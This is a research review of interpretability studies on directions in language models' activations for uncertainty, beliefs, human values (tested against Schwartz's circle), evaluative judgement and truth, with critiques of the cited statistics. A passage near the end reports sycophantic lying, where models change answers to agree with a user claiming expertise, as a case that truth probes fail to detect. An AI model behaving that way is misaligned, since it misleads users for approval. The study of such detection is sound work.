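Other work found uncertainty directions that do affect behaviour. *U-Space* (Braun, Loose and colleagues, 2026) built four such directions in the residual streams of Gemma 4, Qwen3.5 and Magistral, using words that express ambiguity, incompleteness, conflicting evidence and general doubt. Steering along them could make the models hesitate even on simple questions. This is weaker evidence about ordinary reasoning than it seems, because the method starts from words of doubt and finds the directions that promote them in the output. *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity* (2026) uses a stricter criterion, under which steering should affect ambiguous sentences more than matched clear ones.

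The four directions carry information that predictive entropy lacks. Braun and colleagues measured how often a wrong answer got a higher uncertainty score than a right answer of similar length. Guessing would give 50 per cent. In Magistral, the score from the four directions reached 67.6 per cent and predictive entropy reached 62.6. Entropy did better in Qwen3.5, with 68.9 per cent compared with 66.7 for the four directions. Multiplying the two scores gave the best result in all three models, which suggests that a single entropy direction would miss part of what these models represent about their uncertainty.

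### Beliefs take more than one number

A belief state is a probability distribution over the possible hidden causes of the text, updated with each token. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) studied belief states mainly in Llama-3.2-1B, one of the models in the value-vector comparison. The prompts were lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution, and after about 100 numbers the model's predictions roughly matched that distribution.

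Varying the distribution's mean from 300 to 700 traced one curve in the residual stream, and varying its standard deviation traced another at right angles to it. A normal distribution's entropy depends on its standard deviation but not its mean, so points along the first curve represent different beliefs with the same entropy. A single entropy direction could not distinguish them.

The curvature also affects steering. When Sarfati and colleagues moved activations in a straight line from mean 300 towards mean 700, the output at the halfway point had the right mean but far too much spread. Following the curve kept the spread much closer to the correct value. Steering along a straight line can therefore unintentionally change the model's uncertainty.

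Belief states are clearest in small models trained on artificial sequences. In *Beliefs in feedback* (2026), a transformer learned from two processes that influenced each other, and a linear map from its residual stream recovered its beliefs about both, explaining at least 99.2 per cent of the variance. These beliefs may form only late in the network. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) reports that the final layer's output matches the theoretical belief states, while the residual stream just after attention is structured very differently. The location matters because Agarwal and colleagues suggest that language models encode beliefs mainly in attention value vectors.

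More natural text gives a weaker result. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) steered Gemma-2-2B along one of eight unrelated directions as it wrote text, and the active direction changed over time by moving around a ring. He then trained a transformer with 110 million parameters on this text. A linear map from the transformer's residual stream explained 49 per cent of the variance in an ideal observer's beliefs about which direction was active. The same map identified the active direction 58 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent for the ideal observer.

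Much of this doesn't require knowledge of the ring. A control model trained on text whose steering jumped at random among the eight directions still reached 41 per cent. But only the first model arranged the eight states in the correct circular order, which fitted better than any of the 2,519 alternatives. Once Jerpelea excluded text that came after a change of state, the circle no longer appeared in the top two principal components of the state averages. He had to search other directions to find it, so an analysis of only the top components would have missed it.

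## Are directions for human values arranged alike in different models?

In most of the models tested, vectors for related human values point in similar directions. Their arrangement only loosely resembles the circle that psychologists use for these values, since the best match explains about a quarter of the variation in similarity between vectors. The match improves with model size within a family and weakens after instruction tuning. Some of the match may come from related values sharing example texts. These studies examined human-value vectors in the residual stream, so the results do not apply to attention value vectors.

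### Schwartz's circle

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz placed the basic values around a circle on which neighbours are compatible and opposites conflict. A person who values achievement, for example, is more likely to value power than universalism. The ten values form four groups:

- openness to change: self-direction and stimulation
- self-enhancement: achievement and power
- conservation: security, tradition and conformity
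- self-transcendence: benevolence and universalism

Openness to change lies opposite conservation, and self-enhancement lies opposite self-transcendence. Hedonism sits on the border between openness and self-enhancement. A later version of the theory has 19 narrower values, with power, for instance, split into power over people and power over resources.

People's questionnaire answers fit the circle only approximately, so a language model that matched human data perfectly would still deviate from it.

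### Comparing twenty vectors with a circle

*Steering Geometry* (Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues, 2026) used the 19 values and added objectivity as a twentieth. Each example in its dataset has a question, an answer that expresses a value and an answer that is neutral about it. Most of the 26,428 examples started as real arguments that crowdworkers had labelled with values, and a language model wrote the neutral answers. For each value, the researchers sampled 200 examples, set aside a tenth for testing, and took the difference between the average activations for the two kinds of answer.

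They then subtracted the average of all twenty vectors from each one, scaled the results to length one, and calculated the cosine for each of the 190 pairs. The twenty values are 18 degrees apart on the circle, so the theory predicts

T = cos(18° × k)

for two values that are k steps apart. Neighbours should have a cosine of 0.95, values five steps apart a cosine of 0, and opposites, such as self-direction in thought and tradition, a cosine of −1. The Spearman correlation between the predicted and measured cosines shows how well the order of similarities fits the circle.

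A high correlation with the theory does not show that human-value vectors lie in a plane, because vectors can fit Schwartz's circle perfectly on this measure and still span many more than two dimensions. Suppose a quarter of each vector's squared length lies in a common plane, where the vectors form the circle, and the rest lies along a direction unique to that value. Before centring, the cosine is 0.24 between neighbours and −0.25 between opposites. The correlation is exactly 1, yet the top two directions account for only 34 per cent of the variance among the vectors, and the participation ratio is about 12.

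### The fit in different models

The table gives the correlation with the circle for the difference-of-means vectors of base models, meaning models without instruction tuning.

| Family | Correlation by model size |
|---|---|
| Falcon | 0.20 (7B) |
| Mistral | 0.32 (7B) |
| Llama-3.1 | 0.37 (8B) |
| Gemma-3 | 0.13 (1B), 0.30 (4B), 0.41 (12B) |
| Gemma-4 | 0.38 (31B) |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.24 (7B), 0.31 (14B), 0.33 (32B) |
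| Qwen3.5 | 0.25 (0.8B), 0.34 (2B), 0.41 (4B), 0.46 (9B) |

The correlation rises with model size in all three families that include models of several sizes. Size alone does not predict it across families. Qwen3.5-4B has a higher correlation than Gemma-4-31B, which has almost eight times as many parameters.

The ranking of model families is less certain. In a separate comparison of extraction methods, Abootorabi and colleagues report 0.50 for Llama-3.1-8B with the same method, which would put it above Qwen3.5-9B. They do not explain the difference. Sampling probably did not cause it, because a fresh set of examples changed the result by only about 0.03 in each of the two models.

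The extraction method matters about as much as the model. In Qwen3.5-9B, four methods based on differences in activations gave correlations from 0.27 to 0.51. The highest came from a method that first uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time.

Three other methods adjust a vector until adding it makes the model prefer the value-expressing answer. Their vectors had correlations of only 0.03 to 0.12 in Qwen3.5-9B, but still raised the rate of value-expressing choices by 5.5 to 9.6 percentage points, compared with 9.4 to 11.7 for the activation-based methods. Many directions can evidently push a model towards the same answer, so a vector's effect on behaviour does not show that it matches the model's arrangement of values.

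Instruction tuning lowered the difference-of-means correlation in Qwen3.5-9B from 0.46 to 0.24, and the best method's correlation from 0.51 to 0.33. These drops are as large as many of the differences between model families, so a fair comparison has to use only base models or only tuned models.

### Would a simpler arrangement fit as well?

Abootorabi and colleagues report a p-value of about 2 in 100 billion for the correlation of 0.46. Their test treats the 190 pairs as independent observations, although they all come from the same twenty vectors. A better test shuffles the names of the values many times and recalculates the correlation each time. By a rough calculation, shuffling would produce a correlation of 0.46 or higher less than once in 10,000 tries, even if the vectors lay in a plane. Under the same assumption, it would match or exceed Falcon-7B's 0.20 about once in 50 tries. The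 stronger results are therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but the evidence is much weaker than the published p-values imply.

A few tight clusters could produce much of the correlation even if the values were not arranged in a circle. Eleven of the 190 pairs consist of two parts of the same original value, such as security for oneself and security for society. If the vectors in these pairs were similar and all other pairs were equally dissimilar, the correlation with the circle would still be 0.35, even though opposite values would be no further apart than moderately distant ones. Nine of the fourteen models in the table score lower. Clusters alone would not quite account for the highest scores. Recalculating the correlation without the eleven pairs would show how much of the circular arrangement remains.

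Some of the structure may also come from the examples. Crowdworkers could give an argument several labels, so the same text can serve as an example of both caring and concern for equality. If they tended to choose compatible values together, vectors for neighbouring values would share examples and be similar in any model. When Abootorabi and colleagues gave priority to arguments with one label, the correlation fell from 0.46 to 0.32 in Qwen3.5-9B and from 0.50 to 0.43 in Llama-3.1-8B. Only about half of the examples in this set had a single label, so using only single-label arguments could lower the correlation further. The drop may also reflect the different mix of arguments, since the correlation for raw activations fell as well.

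The circle may also follow from word meanings. Texts about helping friends and texts about equality share vocabulary, and both differ from texts about wealth and status. A simple model of which words occur together might therefore place benevolence near universalism and far from power. Paraphrasing all the questions and answers left the correlation at 0.46 in Qwen3.5-9B, so the exact wording is not responsible, but paraphrases keep the topic and so don't rule out this explanation. Researchers could test it by averaging fixed word embeddings over the same answers and comparing their cosines with the circle. None of the studies in this section appears to include that baseline.

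Abootorabi and colleagues also compared the raw average activations for value-expressing answers, without subtracting those for neutral answers. The correlations were 0.22 in Qwen3.5-9B and 0.24 in Llama-3.1-8B. However, cosines within a family of values were only 0.001 to 0.003 higher than those between opposing groups, which suggests that the averages still shared a large offset. Removing it would make this baseline fairer and might raise its score.

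The strongest evidence that the values form more than clusters comes from behaviour. The researchers steered a model towards one value, measured the change in its choices on questions about each of the others, and averaged the changes by distance on the circle. If the circle affects behaviour, the change should decline steadily from neighbouring values to opposite ones. The rank correlation with this pattern was between 0.33 and 0.83 for the activation-based methods in Qwen3.5-9B, and between 0.43 and 0.99 in Llama-3.1-8B. With only ten distances, a correlation above 0.65 or below -0.65 would occur by chance about 5 per cent of the time, so the lower scores are weak evidence. The test questions also came from the same labelled arguments, so overlapping labels could favour neighbouring values here too.

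The same researchers also tested the revised Moral Foundations Theory, which sorts six moral concerns into two families. In both Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, the cosine similarity between difference-of-means vectors was on average about 0.10 higher within a family than between families. The theory doesn't arrange the concerns in a circle, so this result supports clustering by meaning but not a circular order.

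### Spontaneous and prompted values

Han and colleagues studied the circle in instruction-tuned models, using the original ten values. For each value, they extracted one vector from answers given without special instructions and another from answers given after a system prompt told the model to prioritise that value. They then found the shared axis, the direction that best fits both vectors. In layer 14 of Qwen2.5-7B, the top two principal directions of the ten shared axes accounted for 72.5 per cent of the variance, compared with 22 per cent for ten axes at right angles to one another. The shared axes are therefore fairly concentrated, with a participation ratio between 2.1 and 3.7.

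Points can lie close to a plane in any order, so the researchers also rotated and scaled the ten points to match Schwartz's circle as closely as possible. They measured the fit with R², which is 1 for a perfect match, and compared it with the fit for random directions and for the same points with shuffled names. The last column gives an estimate of how often ten points scattered at random in a plane would fit at least as well. The estimate uses the formula 2(1 − R²)⁸ − (1 − 2R²)⁸, which assumes that the values are evenly spaced on the circle.

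| Model | Shared axes, R² | Random directions | Shuffled names | Random points fit as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.294 | 0.231 | 0.170 | 12% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.254 | 0.247 | 0.165 | 19% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.244 | 0.239 | 0.167 | 21% |

Han and colleagues call the match at this level statistically significant, but only Qwen2.5-7B clearly scores higher than the random directions. The narrow published intervals, such as 0.160 to 0.181 for shuffled names in Qwen2.5-7B, seem to describe the average over many shuffles, and a single shuffle can differ greatly from that average. None of the three models would pass a conventional 5 per cent threshold on the estimates in the last column.

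Combining the values into Schwartz's four higher-order groups raises R² to between 0.60 and 0.71, but four points are easy to fit to a square. Random points average 0.50 and would reach Qwen2.5-7B's 0.71 about 17 per cent of the time.

Plots for Qwen2.5-32B, Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B and Gemma-2-9B show similar clusters, and the researchers conclude that the circle is preserved across model designs. They give no fit scores for these four models. All seven models process the same kinds of queries and answers, so seven weak results in the same direction are weaker evidence than they would be if each model were an independent test. The axes for the difference between spontaneous and prompted values do not show the circle, which suggests that the method does not produce it automatically.

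Two models appear in both studies, with opposite rankings. Llama-3.1-8B matches the circle better than Qwen2.5-7B in Abootorabi and colleagues' study, but worse in Han and colleagues' study. One study used base models and the other used tuned ones, and the studies also differ in the number of values, the texts and the measure of fit. The finding that related values cluster is therefore more reproducible than any ranking of model families by how well they match the circle.

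### Opposed values that point the same way

*Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports an exception to the circle in Llama-2-7b-chat. For each of the ten values, GPT-4o wrote 100 texts that promote the value and 100 counterparts that oppose it. The researchers trained a linear classifier to separate the two sets and used the direction it relied on as the human-value vector. At layer 15, vectors in the same Schwartz group were similar, but so were the vectors for security and self-direction. The twenty-value circle places the parts of these two values seven to nine steps apart, which predicts cosines from −0.59 to −0.95.

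Jin and colleagues interpret this as a conflict between how the model and humans understand values. The texts could also explain it. The instructions for the texts promoting each value suggested a "satisfying conclusion." If most of these texts ended happily, all ten vectors would share a component for happy endings.

A component of this kind can make opposed values appear similar. Suppose two vectors have value-specific parts of length 1 that point in opposite directions, plus a common part of length 1.5 at right angles to both. Their cosine is (2.25 − 1) / (2.25 + 1), or 0.38. Subtracting the average over all values, as Abootorabi and colleagues did, would remove the common part. Jin and colleagues describe no such step, so their result does not show that the value-specific parts of security and self-direction agree.

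Common components occur in practice. When Han and colleagues subtracted each spontaneous vector from its prompted counterpart, the ten differences had an average pairwise cosine of 0.48. The instruction to prioritise a value evidently adds a component that depends little on which value is named. Part of a common component could also be a general good-versus-bad direction, if texts that promote a value sound more approving.

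The choice of words also affects the vectors. When Jin and colleagues asked GPT-4o for texts for and against security, 22 of each side's 25 most frequent words were missing from the other side's list. The list for security included "online" and "digital", so the vector would have partly represented computer security. Matching the texts in pairs lowered the number of unshared words to eight. Paired texts still have to differ in some words, and in the late layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct the vectors promote words such as "perseverance" for achievement, "indulge" for hedonism and "compliance" for conformity.

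It is unclear how the arrangement changes from layer to layer. Jin and colleagues show the cosines for every layer only as colour plots, while Abootorabi and colleagues report only the layer in each model that best separates the two kinds of answer. That layer may lie at a different relative depth in each model, although choosing it this way does not directly favour the circle.

### Where concept vectors lie in the cloud

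*Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts* finds that, across 17 models, difference-of-means vectors for concepts lie mostly outside the directions in which the models' representations vary most.

A concept can be easy to read from a direction that holds very little variance, even when the activations have collapsed almost onto a single line. Suppose PC1 holds 9,900 of the activations' total variance of 10,000. Half of the texts express benevolence and half do not, and the averages of the two groups are 4 units apart along a direction at right angles to PC1. This separation adds a variance of 4²/4 = 4, or 0.04 per cent of the total. If the standard deviation within each group is 0.5 along that direction, the averages are eight standard deviations apart and the groups almost never overlap.

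A small angle between a concept vector and the first principal component (PC1) would be more surprising than a large one, because a random direction in 4,096 dimensions typically has a cosine of only about 0.016 with PC1. To show that concept vectors are less aligned with the highest-variance directions than chance would predict, researchers need to compare the variance along concept vectors with the variance along random directions.

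Sampling error has the opposite effect. With 180 unpaired texts in each group, chance differences along PC1 in the example would have a standard deviation of about 10.5, more than twice the real difference of 4. The estimated vector would then point mostly along PC1, unless the large variation cancels between the groups or is absent from the tokens used. A massive activation that is the same in every text cancels in the subtraction. Han and colleagues also average over only the answer's tokens, which excludes the first position, where these activations often occur.

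The residual stream of Qwen2.5-7B collapses almost completely onto PC1 in the middle layers, but the shared axes for the ten human values do not all lie along PC1. If they did, they would form a line, and more than a quarter of the variance among them lies outside their top two directions. Delisle and Tan measured the collapse in the base version of the model and on different tokens, so the two results do not establish the angle between the axes and PC1.

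## Is there one evaluative direction for all domains, or one for each?

The evidence fits partly shared directions better than one universal direction or a separate direction for each domain. When models give an explicit judgement, such as "support" or "wrong", a single axis affects their answers on several subjects. When they only read statements, the direction that separates true from false often changes with the task and the layer. Models also differ greatly in how much they confuse different kinds of goodness. These results come from the residual stream and concern good and bad in general. They do not show how domain restriction affects attention value vectors or how human values are ordered on Schwartz's circle.

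### Three possible arrangements

Suppose a model reads restaurant reviews and court rulings, and each kind of text comes in four grades from awful to excellent. The model could represent the grades in three ways:

- One shared direction separates good from bad in both domains.
- Each domain has its own direction, in its own subspace (the set of points that a few directions can reach).
- Each domain has its own subspace, but the four grades form the same shape in both.

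The table gives made-up positions for activations that each consist of four numbers. Only the positions of the rulings change between arrangements, while the reviews stay fixed.

| Grade | Reviews | Rulings, shared direction | Rulings, separate direction | Rulings, same shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Awful | (−2, 1, 0, 0) | (−2, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, −2, 0) | (0, 0, −2, 1) |
| Poor | (−1, −1, 0, 0) | (−1, −1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, −1, 0) | (0, 0, −1, −1) |
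| Good | (1, −1, 0, 0) | (1, −1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 1, −1) |
| Excellent | (2, 1, 0, 0) | (2, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 2, 0) | (0, 0, 2, 1) |

For reviews, subtracting the average of the two worse grades from the average of the two better ones gives (3, 0, 0, 0). Five tests compare this direction and its subspace with those for rulings.

| Test | Shared direction | Separate directions | Separate subspaces, same shape |
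|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine between the two directions | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Subspace overlap | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Reviews probe applied to rulings (AUROC) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Steering rulings along the reviews direction | works | no effect | no effect |
| Distances between grades | same | different | same |

Subspace overlap extends the cosine to several directions. Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, define it as

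overlap = ‖V_Aᵀ V_B‖² / r

V_A and V_B each have r columns, which are perpendicular unit vectors that span the corresponding subspace, and ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. The overlap ranges from 0 for perpendicular subspaces to 1 for identical ones. For two random r-dimensional subspaces of a d-dimensional space, it averages r/d, which is about 0.05 when r = 200 and d = 4,096.

A probe is a simple classifier trained on activations. AUROC is the chance that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 means guessing and 0 means a perfectly reversed ranking. The steering row assumes that later layers read each domain from the coordinates where its grades differ.

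Only the distances distinguish separate directions from separate subspaces with the same shape. Measuring these distances requires several grades or categories in each domain, because the labels "good" and "bad" give only two points per domain, and two points always lie on a line.

A probe trained on both domains together can't show whether they share one evaluative direction or each have their own, because the direction (3, 0, 3, 0) separates good from bad in both domains under all three arrangements, including those where the domains share nothing.

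Two directions can also be partly aligned. If the reviews direction is (1, 1, 0) and the rulings direction is (1, 0, 1), their cosine is 0.5. Yet if good rulings lie at (1, 0, 1) and bad ones at (−1, 0, −1), the reviews probe separates them perfectly, with scores of 1 and −1.

### An axis for giving judgements

The main evidence for a shared direction comes from *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models* (Lu, Song and Wang, 2025), which tested eight instruction-tuned models. Each model was asked for its opinion on 175 value statements, such as one that abortion should be legal, and answered A for support or B for opposition, or gave a rating from 0 to 9. The paper defined a judgement axis as the first principal component (PC1) of the last-token activations for 134 statements, with support and opposition roughly balanced.

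In Qwen2.5-14B, the first principal component accounted for 26.3 per cent of the variance at layer 28 and correlated at 0.89 with the model's choice. No other component had a correlation above 0.3. That share of variance implies a participation ratio between 3.8 and 14.5, so one direction can dominate a model's judgement even when its activations vary along several dimensions.

Steering along the axis shifted how all eight models rated the sentiment of news headlines. The headline task used the letters M and N, so a preference for the letter A can't explain the effect. In Qwen2.5-14B, steering also changed the choice between words such as "correct" and "incorrect", but not the choice between "apple" and "banana".

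The size of the shift is harder to judge. Lu and colleagues report slopes of up to 0.91 for headline ratings on a scale from 0 to 1, with steering strengths from −1 to 1. Even a rating that jumped from 0 to 1 at the midpoint of the steering range would have a slope of only about 0.7, so the published slopes are probably standardised. If so, they show that steering had a consistent effect but not how many points it added.

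Lu and colleagues also computed a valence axis from judgements of single words and a truth axis from statements about alphabetical order. In Qwen2.5-14B, statements' positions on the truth axis and the judgement axis correlated at 0.995, but the coordinates of the two axes themselves correlated at only 0.64.

Both figures can be correct because activations vary far more along some directions than others. For example, the axes (1, 3) and (1, −3) have a cosine of −0.8. If the two coordinates of the activations are independent, with variances of 100 and 0.01, then texts' positions on the two axes have a correlation of 0.998, and both axes rank the texts almost identically.

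The table gives the similarity between the judgement axis and the other two axes in each model. Its last two columns show how well position along the axis predicted the answers in the alphabet task.

| Model | Similarity to valence axis | Similarity to truth axis | Model's own answer (AUROC) | Correct answer (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.62 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
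| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.56 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.97 | 0.75 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.33 | 0.52 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.68 | 0.51 | 1.00 | 0.71 |

All the similarities are far above the near-zero value expected for random axes. But they vary almost as much within Qwen2.5 as between families, so they don't support ranking the families.

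In seven of the eight models, position along the axis predicted the model's own answer better than it predicted the correct answer. The axis therefore seems to represent agreement more than truth, which is why Lu and colleagues call it a valence–assent axis. Mistral-7B answered only 51 per cent of the questions correctly, although the axis separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.89. The model may have represented the difference but used the wrong threshold for answering "right".

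The axis can also change a model's reasoning. When the researchers steered Qwen2.5-14B towards the false claim that "ice" comes before "house" in the alphabet, the model argued that "i" comes before "h". The axis therefore affects more than the final word of an answer, but all the tasks asked the model to take a position.

### Whether the model is on track

The axis that Jiang and colleagues found also works in several domains, but it tracks the model's chance of success rather than moral value. They built it from 300 synthetic conversations in which a player rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden criterion, such as including a dash, and receives +1 or −1 as feedback. They used the first paragraph after the player has discovered the criterion, and subtracted the average activation before the text satisfies the criterion from the average afterwards.

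In Qwen3-8B, the direction separated tokens before that point from tokens after it with an AUROC above 0.95 on 25 held-out criteria. The "after" tokens always come later in the paragraph, so a direction that only tracked position could do well on this test. The held-out criteria also belong to the same game, so the score doesn't measure transfer to another domain.

Results from mathematics and programming are better evidence of transfer. On competition mathematics problems, the direction separated answers in which the model expressed confidence from those in which it didn't, with an AUROC above 0.75. The direction also gave higher readings for correct code than for corrupted code. Steering towards low values made the model reconsider its mathematical solutions more often and write longer explanations of its code.

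Jiang and colleagues also checked whether the direction simply favours "yes". The effect reversed when they asked whether an answer was incorrect instead of correct, so the direction follows success rather than agreement. It may therefore differ from the axis that Lu and colleagues found, although both transfer between tasks.

Even if domains share one evaluative direction, training can change the reading along it in some domains and not others. After Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on answers from one benchmark, the reading rose for unseen questions from that benchmark but not for a separate mathematics benchmark. The direction also changes with depth, and directions from before layer 13 are nearly orthogonal to those from after it. Comparing an early layer in one domain with a late layer in another could therefore make a shared direction look like two.

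### Good deeds, good sentences and expensive watches

Models differ in how far they separate kinds of goodness. Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026), in *Value Entanglement*, wrote 17 sentences about actions ranging from very immoral to very moral. They made four versions of each with increasing numbers of grammatical errors, and another four that mentioned an irrelevant object, from cheap to expensive. Human ratings of morality and grammar correlated at only 0.05. A model that separates the two should rate an error-free sentence about a crime as grammatical.

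Qwen2.5-7B often didn't rate grammar separately from morality. For example, it rated the grammar of a correct sentence about abandoning children at a rest stop −3.77 on a scale from −10 to 10. The next table shows how strongly several models' grammar ratings correlate with human ratings of grammar and morality, and how strongly their economic ratings correlate with retail prices and human ratings of morality.

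| Model | Grammar rating and human grammar | Grammar rating and morality | Economic rating and price | Economic rating and morality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.96 | 0.09 | 0.61 | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.42 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.81 | 0.14 |
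| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.92 | 0.13 | 0.68 | 0.24 |

The confusion goes mostly one way. Morality affects these models' ratings of grammar and price, but their moral ratings hardly depend on grammar or price and correlate with human ratings at 0.91 or higher. Which domains are confused most also depends on the model. Gemma-3-27B confuses morality with grammar much more than with price, while Qwen3-32B does the reverse.

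The economic result is less certain. Cho and colleagues compared the models' ratings with retail prices and collected no human economic ratings, so morality might have swayed people too. They also asked for the economic value of each sentence, and a model could reasonably rate the donated kidney in a sentence instead of the watch. For grammar, they ruled out the explanation that models rate both errors and immoral acts low because both are rare in text. Morality and grammar ratings still had a correlation of 0.40 in Qwen2.5-7B when the versions were equally predictable.

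The researchers then looked for the same confusion in the activations of several open-weight models. They derived separate vectors for morality, grammar and price and measured each sentence's position along them. In Qwen2.5-7B, the correlation between the moral and grammatical positions peaked at 0.75 in layer 21. For morality and price, the correlation was 0.37 in layer 9 but −0.80 in layer 17, even though the model's economic ratings rose with morality. A correlation from a single layer therefore doesn't reliably predict the model's behaviour.

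Ordinary ablation of a vector did not reliably change ratings, so Cho and colleagues subtracted the component along the vector twice instead of once, which reverses the component's sign. Reversing the moral component in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-7B lowered the correlation between the model's moral ratings and human ones from 0.92 to 0.68. It also improved the grammar ratings in some layers. The correlation between economic ratings and price rose from 0.20 to 0.55 at the best layer.

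The intervention shows that the moral vector affects other kinds of judgement, but not that it carries all of the moral influence. Suppose a rating is g + cm, where g is grammatical quality, m is morality and the two are uncorrelated. Reversing all of m gives g − cm, which correlates with g no better than g + cm does. The correlation can improve if some of the moral influence reaches the rating by another route, because the reversed part can then cancel the rest. This would also explain why removing the component once was less effective.

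Models in the same family tend to show similar degrees of confusion. Parameter count is not a good predictor, with correlations of only 0.03 and −0.08 with the two kinds of confusion across the models tested. Cho and colleagues also found correlated positions in both the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-Small-24B.

### Separate subspaces with a similar shape

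Evidence for the third arrangement comes from concept hierarchies, not evaluations. Sakata and colleagues studied relations such as Osaka being part of Japan in two Llama and two Qwen3 models, covering locations, people, organisations, organisms and research topics. For each of these five domains and each level of the hierarchy, they learned a linear map from the lower concept's activation to the higher concept's, then used the map's inverse to obtain vectors for concepts such as "part of Japan".

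These vectors worked best when the researchers limited the inverse map to about 150 to 250 of the models' 3,000 to 5,000 dimensions. This is a small part of the space, but far more than the single dimension that "evaluative direction" usually refers to.

Maps from one domain often identified the right category in another, but steering transferred much less well. For example, the researchers tried to make a model place Paris in Germany by subtracting the vector for France and adding the one for Germany. Such interventions worked best with maps from the same domain and almost never worked for some pairs of domains. Subspace overlap was also lower between domains than within them. A probe can therefore transfer even when the directions that affect the output do not.

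Models differ more in steering than in decoding. On the same organism examples, decoding accuracy was 75 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B and 80 per cent in Qwen3-14B, but steering succeeded in 53 per cent of cases in Llama and 12 per cent in Qwen. Qwen3-14B may use the information less linearly.

Sakata and colleagues compared shapes using topological data analysis, which summarises features such as clusters and loops without matching individual points. The average distance was 1.88 between two hierarchical domains and 4.87 between a hierarchical domain and nouns from ordinary text. But some of the similarity between hierarchical domains could come from the learned maps, because the hierarchical vectors had passed through them and the nouns' activations had not. Passing the nouns through the same kind of map would make the comparison fairer.

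Evaluations could be arranged the same way, with similar grades in different subspaces for food, law and grammar. The studies of evaluative directions described here don't test this, because they compare axes or scores rather than the distances between several grades.

### Do truth directions transfer?

Researchers have run more of these transfer tests on truth than on moral value. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on five kinds of statement: definitions, empirical facts, logic, facts about fiction, and ethics. An ethics statement counted as "true" if the behaviour it described was ethical, such as giving a jury correct information. In Llama-3.3-70B, probes trained on any one kind transferred well to the others. This is further evidence that models represent "true" and "good" in partly the same way.

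The probes failed on sycophantic lying, where a model changes its answer to agree with a user who claims expertise. Transfer was also near chance when a prompt asked the model to play a dishonest person, which made true statements count as lies. A probe trained on all the sets did well on each one, and Ying and colleagues take this as evidence of a general truth direction. But a joint probe may just add up separate directions, as the reviews and rulings showed. The researchers offer the same explanation for why their general direction steers poorly.

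On factual questions, steering Llama-3.1-8B along domain-specific directions raised the log-probability of the correct answer relative to a wrong one by 0.05 on average, while steering along the general direction lowered it by 0.07. Both effects are small, multiplying the odds by about 1.05 and 0.93.

Ying and colleagues also explain why low cosines can hide good transfer. They propose a cosine weighted by the covariance of the test data:

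cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_Aᵀ Σ w_B / √(w_Aᵀ Σ w_A × w_Bᵀ Σ w_B)

Here w_A and w_B are the probes from two domains and Σ is the covariance of the test activations. This measure explained 98 per cent of the variation in transfer scores, compared with 56 per cent for the ordinary cosine.

The close fit is less surprising than it looks, because the weighted cosine is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test texts. The test domain's own probe separates those texts almost perfectly, so another probe with similar scores will separate them too. The result is still a good reason to distrust ordinary cosines, including those behind the nearly orthogonal truth directions that Azizian and colleagues reported earlier.

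Transfer can also fail within a single subject. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) used statements about which countries cities are in. In Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained on simple statements was nearly perfect on them from layer 4 onwards, but between layers 4 and 10 its AUROC on negated statements was close to 0, meaning it almost always scored false statements above true ones. It did well on both kinds only in later layers.

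Probes also transferred poorly between counting tasks. At layer 25, a probe trained on counts over two cities had an AUROC of only 0.57 on counts over five, although a probe trained on the five-city task reached 0.82. By contrast, a probe trained on single arithmetic operations averaged 0.96 on simple factual statements. Transfer seems to depend more on the kind of reasoning than on the subject.

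*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports an even stronger case of transfer in Llama-3.1-8B. Probes trained on simple factual statements generally outperformed probes trained on academic multiple-choice questions when both were tested on those questions. Simple statements may give a cleaner training signal, so weak performance by an in-domain probe doesn't necessarily mean that the domain lacks a truth direction.

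Post-training can reduce how much domains share an evaluative direction. In Llama-3.3-70B, probes trained on the non-ethical statements had an AUROC of 0.62 on sycophantic lying, compared with 0.74 in the corresponding base model. Ying and colleagues found a similar drop in Qwen2.5 models, so it is not specific to Llama. However, most of the detailed transfer figures come from Llama models, which leaves little basis for ranking model families.

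### Where the findings really disagree

Model differences can't fully explain the disagreement, because versions of Llama-3.1-8B show both shared and domain-specific patterns. Steering along the judgement axis shifts the model's headline ratings, but its truth probes fail on harder counting tasks and its concept subspaces differ between domains. The studies use different tasks and measure different outcomes.

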